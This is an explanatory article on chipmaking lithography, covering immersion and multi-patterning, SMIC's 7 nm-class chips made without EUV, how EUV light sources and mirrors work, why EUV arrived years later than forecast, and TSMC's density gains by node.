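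Microscope makers had immersed lenses in liquid for centuries, and IBM described the method for lithography in the 1980s. In 2002 Burn Lin, who led lithography research at TSMC, argued for using it with 193 nm light. In ASML's own history, *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, Hofman (2023) traces the company's project to a December 2001 conference that was supposed to be about 157 nm. ASML had images from a prototype by autumn 2003. Yet in August 2003, Silverman's plan for 2007 still relied on dry lenses with an NA of 0.93 and every available optical trick.

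The industry then changed course quickly. More than 350 people from 120 companies met in Los Angeles to compare the options. Hogan reports in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* that they chose 193 nm immersion as the most likely technology for 2007 and 2009.

Bubbles in the water under the lens spoiled the image, and stray droplets reacted with the resist. Moving the wafer more slowly would have helped but made the machines too expensive to run. ASML's engineers instead built a ring around the last lens element to hold the water in place. Hofman reports that later versions let wafers move three times as fast with a tenth of the defects. The first machine for volume production, in 2006, had an NA of 1.2, and later ones reached 1.35. Raising the NA from 0.93 to 1.35 reduces the smallest half-pitch by 31 percent if k₁ stays the same.

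Immersion also made focusing easier. For a given pitch, the beams travel closer to the vertical in water than in air, so the image stays sharp over a greater range of heights. Engineers lose part of this gain when they use the higher NA to print finer lines.

### Correcting the image on the mask

Changes to the mask and to the angle of the light lower k₁. Diffraction rounds off corners, shortens lines, and makes an isolated line print differently from one in a dense group. In optical proximity correction, software simulates these distortions and alters the mask to compensate, for example by lengthening a line that would print too short. Designers also flank isolated lines with lines too thin to print. These make the isolated lines print more like those in a dense group and keep them in focus over a greater range.

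Phase-shift masks use interference. In one type, every second opening delays the light by half a wavelength, so light from neighbouring openings cancels where it overlaps and the line between them stays dark. The delay also eliminates the central beam and leaves one beam on each side of the vertical, at an angle whose sine is λ/(2p), where p is the pitch. Both beams pass through the lens if λ/(2p) is no larger than the NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 λ/NA, the same limit as for tilted light. A more widely used type lets a little out-of-step light through the dark areas, which sharpens the edges of the image.

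Working near this floor restricts the design, because the light that prints the tightest lines works in only one direction and may print wider spacings in the same layer poorly. Designers therefore increasingly drew critical layers as parallel lines.

### Splitting a layer between two masks

Even with all these methods, the finest pitch that one exposure can practically print is about 80 nm. Semiconductor Engineering reports that one exposure was enough down to the 28 nm node, but not for some critical layers at 22 and 20 nm. Chipmakers then turned to multi-patterning, which doesn't change any term in the formula.

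The simplest version is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. To produce lines at a pitch of 40 nm:

1. Software divides the design between two masks so that neighbouring lines are on different masks. Each mask then has a pitch of 80 nm.
2. The factory prints the first mask and etches its lines into a hard mask, a durable film on top of the layer.
3. It coats the wafer with fresh resist, aligns the second mask so that its lines fall in the gaps between the first, and exposes and etches again.
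4. The hard mask now carries both sets of lines, and a final etch transfers them to the layer below.

Each exposure stays above the k₁ floor of 0.25 while the combined pattern goes below it, according to Silicon Semiconductor. A half-pitch of 20 nm corresponds to an effective k₁ of 20 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.14.

Alignment matters much more with this method. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, every line from the second mask has a gap of 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other. This changes the electrical behaviour of the wires and can cause short circuits. In practice, Semiconductor Engineering put the reduction in pitch from double patterning at 30 percent, which would take an 80 nm pitch to 56 nm instead of halving it to 40 nm.

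### Letting a film set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this alignment problem by printing the lines only once:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etch directed straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides. These remaining strips are called spacers.
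4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The factory etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.

The thickness of the film now sets the width of the lines, and factories can control it far more precisely than they can define an edge with light. They can halve the pitch again by using the spacers as mandrels and repeating the process, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP).

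| Method | Exposures to form the lines | Pitch from an 80 nm exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 80 nm |
| LELE | 2 | 40 nm in theory, about 56 nm in practice |
| SADP | 1, plus cuts | 40 nm |
| SAQP | 1, plus cuts | 20 nm |

Errors can still build up. If a mandrel is 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm, a fault engineers call pitch walking. The process also makes only parallel lines, joined into loops around the ends of the mandrels, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into separate wires. The cuts must land accurately on lines much finer than a single exposure can print. Applied Materials' head of patterning strategy told Semiconductor Engineering that the cuts were the big challenge even for eightfold patterning, which was technically possible.

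### What the extra steps cost

Designs had about 40 mask layers at the 45 and 40 nm nodes and 60 at 14 and 10 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Before 7 nm production began, a Samsung manager expected 80 to 85 at that node without EUV, and an ASML manager expected EUV to reduce the total to the 60s or even the 50s. Samsung planned to use EUV and ASML sells the machines, so both had reasons to make the alternative look bad. When Samsung (2018) announced its 7 nm EUV process, it said the process needed about 20 percent fewer masks. A 20 percent reduction from 80 to 85 masks would leave 64 to 68, which is within the higher part of ASML's range.

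Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a much more dramatic comparison, with up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm with DUV and nine with EUV. These numbers match a 2014 prediction by ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, reported in *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. They cannot cover the whole chip, since chips at 45 nm already needed about 40 masks. Van den Brink also said, in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, that some 7 nm layers would need as many as 13 passes through a scanner without EUV. Samsung later gave a figure of up to four masks for a layer that EUV prints with one. The sounder estimate for a complete 7 nm chip is about 80 masks with DUV and 65 with EUV.

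Each mask layer also adds 1 to 1.5 days to production, so removing 16 masks saves 16 to 24 days, somewhat less than the month ASML promised. The whole process took close to five months at 7 nm with multi-patterning. Such delays slow learning as well as deliveries, because engineers who change an early step may wait months to see how it affects the finished chips.

Each step can also introduce defects. For example, if 20 additional steps each ruin 0.5 percent of the chips, about 90 percent survive them all (0.995²⁰). At a loss of 2 percent per step, only 67 percent would survive. Multi-patterning is therefore affordable when every step works almost perfectly, but several unreliable new steps make it very expensive.

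### Intel's 10 nm and TSMC's 7 nm

In 2014 Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, said that even 7 nm was "doable in my opinion without EUV". Intel was then preparing its 10 nm process, which was originally due in 2015, according to MacRumors. In April 2018 Intel delayed volume production to 2019. TOP500's *Intel on defensive again regarding chip manufacturing plans* gives the 2019 holiday season as the date for 10 nm consumer chips, about four years later than originally planned.

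Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, blamed the low yields on the lack of EUV and the effect of so much multi-patterning on defects, according to DVHardware. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* reports that some features needed four, five or six rounds of patterning. Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production* reports that Krzanich also admitted Intel "bit off a little too much" by trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as at 14 nm. Intel took on further risks in the same process by introducing cobalt wiring and placing contacts directly on top of active gates.

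TSMC, using the same kind of scanner, started volume production of its first 7 nm process in April 2018, as AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* (2018) reported. It had decided not to wait for EUV because it wanted to reach 7 nm before its rivals. TSMC's and Intel's nodes were roughly comparable despite their names, but their finest wires differed in pitch. TSMC's had a pitch of 40 nm, which SADP could just reach from mandrels printed at 80 nm. Intel's had a pitch of 36 nm, which with SADP would have required mandrels at 72 nm, the theoretical floor for a single exposure. Intel instead used SAQP, which required a second round of spacers and more difficult cuts for a pitch only 10 percent finer.

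EUV then brought TSMC a moderate improvement at the same node. AnandTech's *Beyond 10 nm at TSMC* predicted that the version with some EUV layers would reduce chip area by roughly 10 to 20 percent and shorten production time. TSMC reported that this version, N7+, matched the yields of the original process, by then in volume production for more than a year. The company also says N6, a later 7 nm-class process with EUV, yields better than the DUV-only original because it needs fewer masks.

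### SMIC's chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has never been able to buy an EUV machine, because export controls have blocked their sale to China since 2019. It was shipping 7 nm-class chips by mid-2022 and has since introduced two denser versions of the process. It uses the latest, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor.

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut this chip open and compared it under an electron microscope with one made on TSMC's N6 process. They put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 at 107.7 million. Both chips space their gates 57 nm apart, but SMIC's rows of circuits are 228 nm high and TSMC's are 240 nm, which accounts for the whole 5 percent difference in density. SMIC shortened its rows partly by placing contacts over active gates, as Intel had done at 10 nm.

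The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest processors on its 18A process, which uses EUV. SMIC makes these wires with SAQP, as it does the fins of its transistors, for which it prints lines 128 nm apart and divides the pitch by four to get 32 nm. But a chip's density depends on more than its finest wires, and N+3 still has 38 percent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that it also remains well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

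Evidence on yield and volume is indirect. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wire pitch, but based this on the chip's structure, not on measured yields. Huawei sells the Kirin 9030 in its flagship phones, so SMIC can make at least millions of square millimetres of working silicon, at a cost that Huawei or the Chinese state is willing to bear. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, which could increase output. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

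Success with phone chips doesn't guarantee success with AI chips, which are usually much larger. The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, measures about 140 square millimetres. Suppose half of these chips work and defects fall at random. A chip four times as large would then work only if all four quarters had no defects, which would happen 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6 percent. Chipmakers can still use many defective large chips by switching off the faulty cores, so the real loss is smaller.

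SMIC's progress also gives a rough idea of how fast density can grow without EUV. From N+2, which reached phones in late 2023, to N+3 about two years later, the gate spacing and the height of the circuit rows both fell by 9.5 percent, which together raise density by 22 percent. One processor core whose design hardly changed shrank by about 22 percent, which implies a 28 percent gain in density, although better layout probably contributed. At these rates, density would double every six to seven years. SMIC also lacks other foreign tools and design software, so this is a pessimistic estimate of what a company without EUV could achieve, but SMIC was following a path that TSMC and Intel had already shown to be possible.

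7 nm chips can be made without EUV, and SMIC has slightly exceeded the density of a process that used it. Even on TSMC's 3 nm chips, DUV machines still print most layers. EUV removed many of the steps that made each further reduction in feature size slower and riskier. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would probably have to extend quadruple patterning to the wires that connect neighbouring circuits, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to this process to take longer and cost more than the last one.

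## How EUV lithography works and why it arrived late

EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about 14 times shorter than the 193 nm light that chipmakers kept using down to the 7 nm node. One exposure can therefore print patterns that would otherwise take several. But glass and air absorb EUV light, no lamp emits it, and the lasers that can produce it are dimmer and more complicated than a hot plasma source. Engineers had to replace the light source, the lenses, the masks and the resist. The first EUV images were made in 1986, and the first phone with an EUV-made chip came out 33 years later, in 2019.

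### The gain in resolution

Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33. In a talk for ASML, *EUV Source for Lithography*, Fomenkov (2018) gave their resolution as 13 nm, which implies a k₁ of 0.32:

half-pitch = 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm.

EUV prints lines about three times finer than the best 193 nm machines, which reach about 40 nm in one exposure. The shorter wavelength alone would make the lines 14 times finer, but EUV machines have an NA only a quarter of the 1.35 that immersion lenses reach, and a slightly higher k₁.

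The new wavelength also moved chipmakers away from the k₁ floor of 0.25. Printing the finest wires of a "5 nm" chip (a half-pitch of 18 nm) in one exposure would take an impossible k₁ of 0.13 with immersion, but 0.44 with EUV. A layout with both horizontal and vertical lines needs a k₁ of about 0.39 in practice, so with EUV designers no longer have to draw such a layer as parallel lines and cut them afterwards. EUV hardly reduces depth of focus, because its small NA makes up for its short wavelength. λ/NA² is 124 nm for EUV and, before counting the benefit of water, 106 nm for immersion.

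### Turning tin into light

The light comes from drops of molten tin. Fomenkov and Semiconductor Engineering describe these steps:

1. A droplet generator melts tin and pushes it through a nozzle with pressurised gas. Vibrations break the jet into tiny droplets, which merge in flight into larger ones a little under 30 micrometres (µm) across. About 50,000 of these cross a vacuum vessel every second at 80 metres per second, 1.6 mm apart.
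2. A camera detects each droplet and triggers a carbon dioxide laser. A weak first pulse, the pre-pulse, flattens the droplet into a pancake of mist.
3. A much stronger main pulse turns the mist into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The tin ions emit light in a band around 13.5 nm.
4. A bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, gathers the light. It has the shape of an ellipsoid with the plasma at one focus, so the light it reflects meets again at the other. There, at the "intermediate focus", the light enters the scanner, and engineers quote the power of a source at this point.

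The pre-pulse helps because the main beam is much wider than a droplet. In Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013), Nigel Farrar of the light-source maker Cymer explained that the pre-pulse expanded a 30 µm droplet to 100 µm. That gives the main beam 11 times the area of tin to hit.

Fomenkov breaks the power of a source down into four factors:

EUV power = laser power × conversion efficiency × transmission × (1 − dose overhead).

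Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. Dose overhead is the share of output that the control system reserves to even out differences between pulses. In a source from 2018, 21.5 kilowatts of laser light struck the tin, the conversion efficiency was 6 percent and the overhead was 10 percent. The source delivered 250 watts (W), so the transmission from the tin to the scanner must have been about 22 percent. The collector reflects only 41 percent of the light, and other losses, probably including absorption by gas in the vessel, account for the rest. In all, about 1.2 percent of the laser's energy reached the scanner as EUV light.

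Each exploding droplet also sprays tin towards the collector mirror. Hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure slows the tin ions, and hydrogen atoms react with tin on the mirror to form a gas, which pumps can remove. Fomenkov reported that the mirror still lost up to 0.3 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses and lasted about 150 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 35 days of continuous firing, after which the mirror would have lost about a third of its reflectivity.

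### Mirrors in place of lenses

A lens has to let light through, but Diefendorff (2000) reported in *Extreme Lithography* that no known material was transparent at wavelengths much below 157 nm. Air also absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to keep the whole light path in a vacuum.

Ordinary mirrors absorb nearly all EUV light that strikes them head-on, so EUV mirrors carry a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. The stack Diefendorff describes had 40 pairs, each about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength. Each pair reflects a little light. Light reflected one pair deeper travels a full wavelength further, so the reflections leave the mirror in step and reinforce one another. Together they return about 70 percent of the light. More pairs would add little, because each extra pair contributes less while errors in the layers accumulate.

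Such a stack reflects well only near one wavelength. According to Laser Focus World, developers chose 13.5 nm in the late 1990s to match the best mirrors available. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's own history, calls 13.5 nm the sweet spot for tin plasma. The mirrors explain the choice better, because the American prototype of 2000 made its light from xenon, at 13.4 nm, and source developers did not settle on tin and carbon dioxide lasers until 2006.

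Inside the scanner, one group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask. The mask is also a multilayer mirror, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing film on top. Six more mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the resist. If the light bounces off ten mirrors and each reflects 70 percent, the share that remains is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

A 250 W source would then put about 7 W on the wafer. Published estimates differ, partly because they include different surfaces. Semiconductor Engineering puts the scanner's transmission at 4 percent, which would be consistent with nine reflections, while Laser Focus World gives less than 1 percent for everything between the intermediate focus and the wafer. ASML does not disclose the figure, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

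Small changes in the mirrors greatly affect how much light gets through. Ten mirrors with a reflectivity of 65 percent instead of 70 would pass less than half as much light, and adding two mirrors would also halve it. In the designs of 2000 that Diefendorff describes, going from four projection mirrors to six would raise the NA from 0.14 to 0.25 but let only half as much light through, so finer resolution required a stronger source.

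The mirrors also have to be very smooth. Scattered light increases with 1/λ², so a given roughness scatters about 200 times as much light at 13.5 nm as at 193 nm. Bernd Geh of Zeiss, the German optics company that makes ASML's mirrors, put the typical error in a mirror's shape at about 0.05 nm, a fraction of the width of an atom, compared with 200 nm in a high-end camera lens (Hogan 2019, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is – Finally – Ready*).

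### Photon noise

The energy of a photon is inversely proportional to its wavelength. An EUV photon, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, carries about 92 electronvolts, which is 14.3 times (193 / 13.5) the 6.4 electronvolts of a 193 nm photon. The same amount of energy therefore contains about one-fourteenth as many photons in EUV light as in 193 nm light.

Engineers measure the dose a resist receives in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). At 20 mJ/cm², which ASML assumed when it quoted the speed of its machines, about 14 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, compared with 194 photons of 193 nm light. Photons arrive at random, so if a spot absorbs N of them on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N. This variation is larger relative to N when N is small.

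Consider a contact hole, which will hold a vertical connection between two layers, and suppose that the resist absorbs a fifth of the photons:

| | EUV, 13 nm square | 193 nm light, 40 nm square |
|---|---|---|
| Photons arriving per square nanometre | 13.6 | 194 |
| Photons absorbed in the hole | about 460 | about 62,000 |
| Typical random variation | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The number of photons absorbed per hole varies more with EUV because each photon carries more energy and because the hole is smaller. A variation of 4.7 percent matters because a chip can have billions of holes, and one missing connection can ruin it. Suppose a hole fails to open when it absorbs at least 30 percent fewer photons than average. Under the usual formula for random arrivals (the Poisson distribution), this happens to six or seven holes in a trillion. On chips with ten billion holes each, about one chip in 15 would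 have a failed hole. If the factory halved the dose to work faster, every chip would have about 10,000 failed holes.

In a real resist, an EUV photon knocks electrons loose, and these spread and blur the pattern. The molecules that react to light are also scattered at random. Geh roughly calculated how good patterning could be if photon statistics were the only source of noise, and found that real processes were 5 to 11 times worse. Better resists and etching can therefore still reduce defects, such as rough edges, touching lines and missing holes, without extra light.

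A factory can also raise the dose, but each wafer then takes longer to expose unless the source becomes more powerful. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2016 that EUV resists needed a dose of about 31 mJ/cm², while 20 mJ/cm² would have brought the cost close to that of immersion lithography with triple patterning. Faster resists would have saved money but increased noise, so chipmakers needed a stronger source to get both low noise and high speed.

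### From the first images to a single supplier

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips with X-rays but had no way to focus them. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, he then read a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee on the first multilayer mirrors for wavelengths of 10 to 100 nm. He used such mirrors to project images and presented the results in 1986 to an audience that found them hard to believe.

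Researchers in the United States met similar doubts. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes a Bell Laboratories proposal to the US government in the same year. The reviewers answered that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 µm, but chipmakers were printing finer lines within 20 years.

Bill Brinkman of Bell Laboratories nevertheless persuaded the Department of Energy to fund research at its Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. In 1993, the researchers renamed their method from "soft X-ray projection lithography" to "extreme ultraviolet". The new name distanced it from X-ray lithography, which was failing, and made it sound like an extension of the successful deep ultraviolet lithography.

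The department's funding ended in the mid-1990s. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium of chipmakers that committed $250 million to the work of three national laboratories. The same year, the research consortium SEMATECH compared the candidates to succeed optical lithography, which included X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. EUV came fourth by VerWey's account and last by Diefendorff's.

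ASML began its own programme in 1997 and hired Jos Benschop to run it. The company formed a European research group with Zeiss and others in 1998 and joined EUV LLC a year later. The US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, and a former head of EUV LLC later wrote that this had prevented strong competition. Canon had stopped developing EUV machines by 2009 and Nikon stopped in 2011, which left ASML as the only developer.

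ASML shipped two prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. By then it was short of cash, and in 2012 its largest customers agreed to pay for further development in return for shares. VerWey puts Intel's commitment at $4 billion and Samsung's and TSMC's at $1 billion each. Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which made the light source, and completed the purchase in 2013.

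Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had started producing wafers with EUV. According to TSMC (2019), its N7+ process entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019. The first product with an EUV-made chip, Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phone, went on sale that year.

### The expected dates

EUV LLC wanted a factory-ready machine "on the floor in 2004". LaPedus recalls in *Challenges Grow For EUV* that the consortium expected production to start at the 65 nm node. In June 2000 its schedule called for the first production machines in late 2005, although it did not yet have a practical light source. Diefendorff reported that its prototype then used a 1,700 W laser to produce about 10 W of EUV light at the plasma, of which about 1 W reached the mask. The developers considered the laser far too bulky for a factory and hoped mainly to use an electric discharge instead.

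*Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (Halfhill, 2003) reported that Intel planned pilot production with EUV for 2007 or 2008 and mass production at the 32 nm node in 2009. IBM refused to name a date. It was unsure when exposure machines and defect-free masks would be available and how long chipmakers could keep using older light sources, and all three doubts proved justified.

SemiWiki reports a talk in which Wally Rhines, who headed the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, described the industry's forecasts for EUV. In 2003 the industry expected EUV in 2009, in 2005 it expected it in 2011, and in 2006 it expected it in 2013. The expected date had slipped four years in three years. Levinson (2009), in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing*, still thought 2013 possible.

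In October 2011, ASML expected EUV machines to reach commercially viable speeds by the middle of 2012 and enter production use in the first half of 2013, according to *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011). In *ITRS lithography roadmap* (2015), Neisser and Wurm noted that they had earlier suggested 2014 for first use, and cited an industry roadmap that had since moved it to 2017 or 2018. Early in 2016, ASML was aiming for around 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*.

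| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected date | Expected wait | Actual wait, to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | EUV LLC | 2004 (machine) | about 6 years | about 21 years |
| 2000 | EUV LLC | late 2005 (machines) | 5 years | 19 years |
| 2003 | Intel | 2009 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 2005 | Industry, as cited by SemiWiki | 2011 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 2006 | Industry, as cited by SemiWiki | 2013 | 7 years | 13 years |
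| 2009 | Levinson | 2013 at the earliest | 4 years | 10 years |
| 2011 | ASML | first half of 2013 | 2 years | 8 years |
| 2012 | Neisser and Wurm | 2014 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 2014 | Industry roadmap | 2017 or 2018 | 3 to 4 years | 5 years |
| 2016 | ASML | around 2018 | 2 years | 3 years |

EUV LLC's dates are for delivering machines, which comes before volume production of chips. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, so the consortium's forecasts were eight or nine years too early even for delivery. Hofman quotes Benschop telling a 2019 workshop that he had once forecast volume production for 2006 and was off by 13 years.

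Forecasts made up to 2012 underestimated the wait for EUV by a factor of two to four. Those made closer to the date weren't much more accurate, and ASML's 2011 forecast was off by as large a factor as any. The forecasts of 2014 and 2016 were much better, with actual waits about one and a half times as long as expected. By then the light source worked and needed only a few times more power, whereas before 2012 the developers still needed improvements that nobody had demonstrated.

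Tripling an engineer's estimate would have worked well for EUV, but that rule comes from a single technology that succeeded. Lithography with 157 nm light, X-rays and electron beams also had planned production dates, and none of them took over leading-edge production, so a fair correction for optimism has to allow for technologies that never reach production.

### Why power set the schedule

The time needed to expose a wafer is the dose times the area, divided by the power that reaches the wafer. A machine with a weak source can print perfect patterns, but too slowly to pay for itself. According to Laser Focus World, EUV had to process about 100 wafers an hour to be worth the switch from multi-patterning. In 2012, sources at customer sites delivered 11 W, enough for seven wafers an hour.

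Neisser and Wurm calculated how far EUV still had to go in 2015. For the metal layers of a 7 nm chip, it would save money over multi-patterning if the source delivered about 125 W and the resist needed 20 mJ/cm². The best reported source power was 80 W, and good resists needed 40 mJ/cm² or more, so speed had to improve three- to fourfold. The sources were also running only 51 percent of the time.

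Chipmakers generally wanted a 250 W light source before they would commit to volume production. ASML at one point expected to reach this power in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum, but Cymer's source produced 55 W that year.

| Year | Demonstrated by developers | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | | 1 W |
| 2011 | 30 W | |
| 2012 | | 11 W |
| 2013 | 40–55 W | |
| 2015 | | 80 W |
| 2016 | 200 W | |
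| 2017 | 250 W | 130 W |
| 2018 | | 250 W |
| 2022 | 500 W | |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | |
| 2026 | | 600 W |

Results from the laboratory took a year or more to reach factories. In July 2017, Semiconductor Engineering reported that ASML had met the 250 W target at its own site but would first ship its new machine with 140 W. Semiconductor Digest's *EUVL technology status update* (2017) reported a stable 130 W at customer sites that October. This gap probably explains why ASML's *Our business strategy* dates the 250 W milestone to 2018.

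Power rose 25-fold from the 10 W of the early sources to 250 W, and Fomenkov's figures show where most of the increase came from:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Laser power, from 20 to 40 kW | 2.0 times |
| Conversion efficiency, from 2 to 6% | 3.0 times |
| Dose overhead, from 50 to 10% | 1.8 times |
| Remainder, probably better transmission | about 2.3 times |
| Total | 25 times |

The largest gain came from higher conversion efficiency, mainly because of the pre-pulse. Cymer had shown early results with pre-pulses in 2011, but finding the right droplet shape took years of simulations and experiments. An ASML director told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that the rapid progress of the previous year or so had come from understanding the physics of this step.

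Low source power also held up other parts of the technology. IEEE Spectrum quotes Greg McIntyre of the Belgian research centre Imec as saying that rising power had encouraged work on masks, resists and pellicles. A pellicle is a thin film that keeps dust off a mask, and it was itself hard to develop. EUV light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back, so a film that transmits 83 percent of the light on each pass transmits only 69 percent in total. A stronger source made such losses tolerable.

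Masks might have delayed EUV even if the source had been ready. Any defect in the mask's mirror stack, which lies under the pattern, can print on every chip. Neisser and Wurm write that an industry programme took ten years, until 2014, to produce a blank mask without any harmful defects larger than 50 nm. Machines also broke down too often. According to Fomenkov, the newest model was available for production 40 percent of the time at the end of March 2018 and 70 to 80 percent by that November, while chipmakers expected about 95 percent from older scanners. Still, Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* calls the source by far the main reason that EUV missed its intended start around 2010. The timing supports this, since Samsung and TSMC accepted the machines in 2018, the year 250 W sources were running at customers' sites.

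A lack of money was also part of the problem. The 2011 article on ASML's roadmap blames underinvestment in light sources. ASML had assigned only a small team and modest resources to its first prototype in 2001. VerWey cites early estimates that EUV LLC's budget was about $60 million a year, a small fraction of the $6 billion that customers promised in 2012. In the six years after that investment, source power in customers' machines rose from 11 W to 250 W. The money probably sped up this increase but cannot explain all of it, since the pre-pulse was already under development.

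ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W EUV source in April 2025. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that the best industrial source delivers 600 W and that no obstacles remain to turning the 1,000 W version into a product. The 1,000 W source hits 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000, which would account for the whole increase in power. According to heise online, it fires three laser pulses per droplet, or 300,000 a second, and ASML wants to have it on the market by 2030. Demonstrated power grew more than eightfold between 2011 and 2017, but took about eight years to grow another fourfold.

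### Too early about the end, too early about the rescue

Some people were too pessimistic about EUV. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." SemiWiki's writer declared that it would not happen, and Chris Mack once bet his Lotus sports car against it. By 2016 Mack was slightly more hopeful. He still thought EUV might arrive after chipmakers had run out of generations to use it for, but pointed out that the slowdown of Moore's law could give it time to catch up. Chipmakers did fall behind their old schedule, as Intel did with its 10 nm process.

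EUV's developers and their customers expected it too early, at a time when forecasters also thought the older optical technology was nearly finished. According to Halfhill, critics predicted in 2001 that optical lithography would reach its limit at 65 nm, but it lasted until the first 7 nm chips. Forecasters underestimated how much engineers could get out of equipment they knew well and overestimated how fast they could solve new problems.

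These two errors were connected. VerWey notes that the success of older lithography in the early 2000s made EUV less urgent for chipmakers while its hardest problems were still unsolved. That success also raised the standard EUV had to meet. In 2000, EUV's developers compared their costs with those of 157 nm machines, but by 2015 they had to beat quadruple patterning, which already worked.

The two forecasting errors also offset each other. Optical lithography lasted longer than predicted, so chipmakers could keep shrinking features while EUV was late, though later nodes took more masks and more time. If optical lithography had stopped at 65 nm and EUV had still arrived in 2019, chipmakers would have had no way to print finer lines for more than a decade. Anyone who uses this record to dismiss a warning that a current technology is nearly exhausted should also expect the replacement to arrive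 later than its developers say.

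## What EUV and other advances did to transistor density

Transistor density kept growing after EUV entered production in 2019, but more slowly. TSMC roughly tripled the density of its logic circuits in the three years before EUV. Over the next five and a half years it multiplied density by 2.4, and its roadmap implies a doubling about every eight years. The slowdown happened because some of the dimensions that set density have almost stopped shrinking, for reasons that have little to do with lithography, and not because of EUV.

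### TSMC's nodes from 16 nm to 2029

Logic circuits do a chip's computing. Next to them sits SRAM, a fast memory that stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The density gains below are TSMC's own figures for logic unless marked otherwise, and the last four rows are plans. (The A in the newest names stands for angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre.)

| Node | Volume production | Stated density gain | SRAM cell (µm²) | EUV layers |
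|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | | about 0.07 | 0 |
| N10 | early 2017 | about 2 times 16 nm | | 0 |
| N7 | second quarter of 2018 | more than 3 times 16 nm | 0.027 | 0 |
| N7+ | 2019 | 1.2 times N7 | | about 5 |
| N6 | 2020 | 1.18 times N7 | | not published |
| N5 | first half of 2020 | 1.84 times N7 | 0.021 | about 15 |
| N3 | end of 2022 | 1.7 times N5 | 0.0199 | about 25 |
| N3E | late 2023 | 1.6 times N5 | 0.021 | about 19 |
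| N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | up to 1.2 times N3E | 0.021 | not published |
| A16 | 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10 times N2P (whole chip) | | |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times N2 | | |
| A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times A14 | | |
| A12 | 2029 | denser than A16, no figure | | |

The layer counts are outside estimates. Those for N7+ and N5 come from SemiWiki, and those for N3 and N3E come from a China Renaissance analyst quoted in Shilov (2023), *TSMC's 3nm Journey*. The size of the 16 nm memory cell is calculated from an example in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), where 4 billion SRAM transistors take up 45 square millimetres. The N10 figure is N7's gain over 16 nm divided by N7's gain over N10, which is more than 60 percent.

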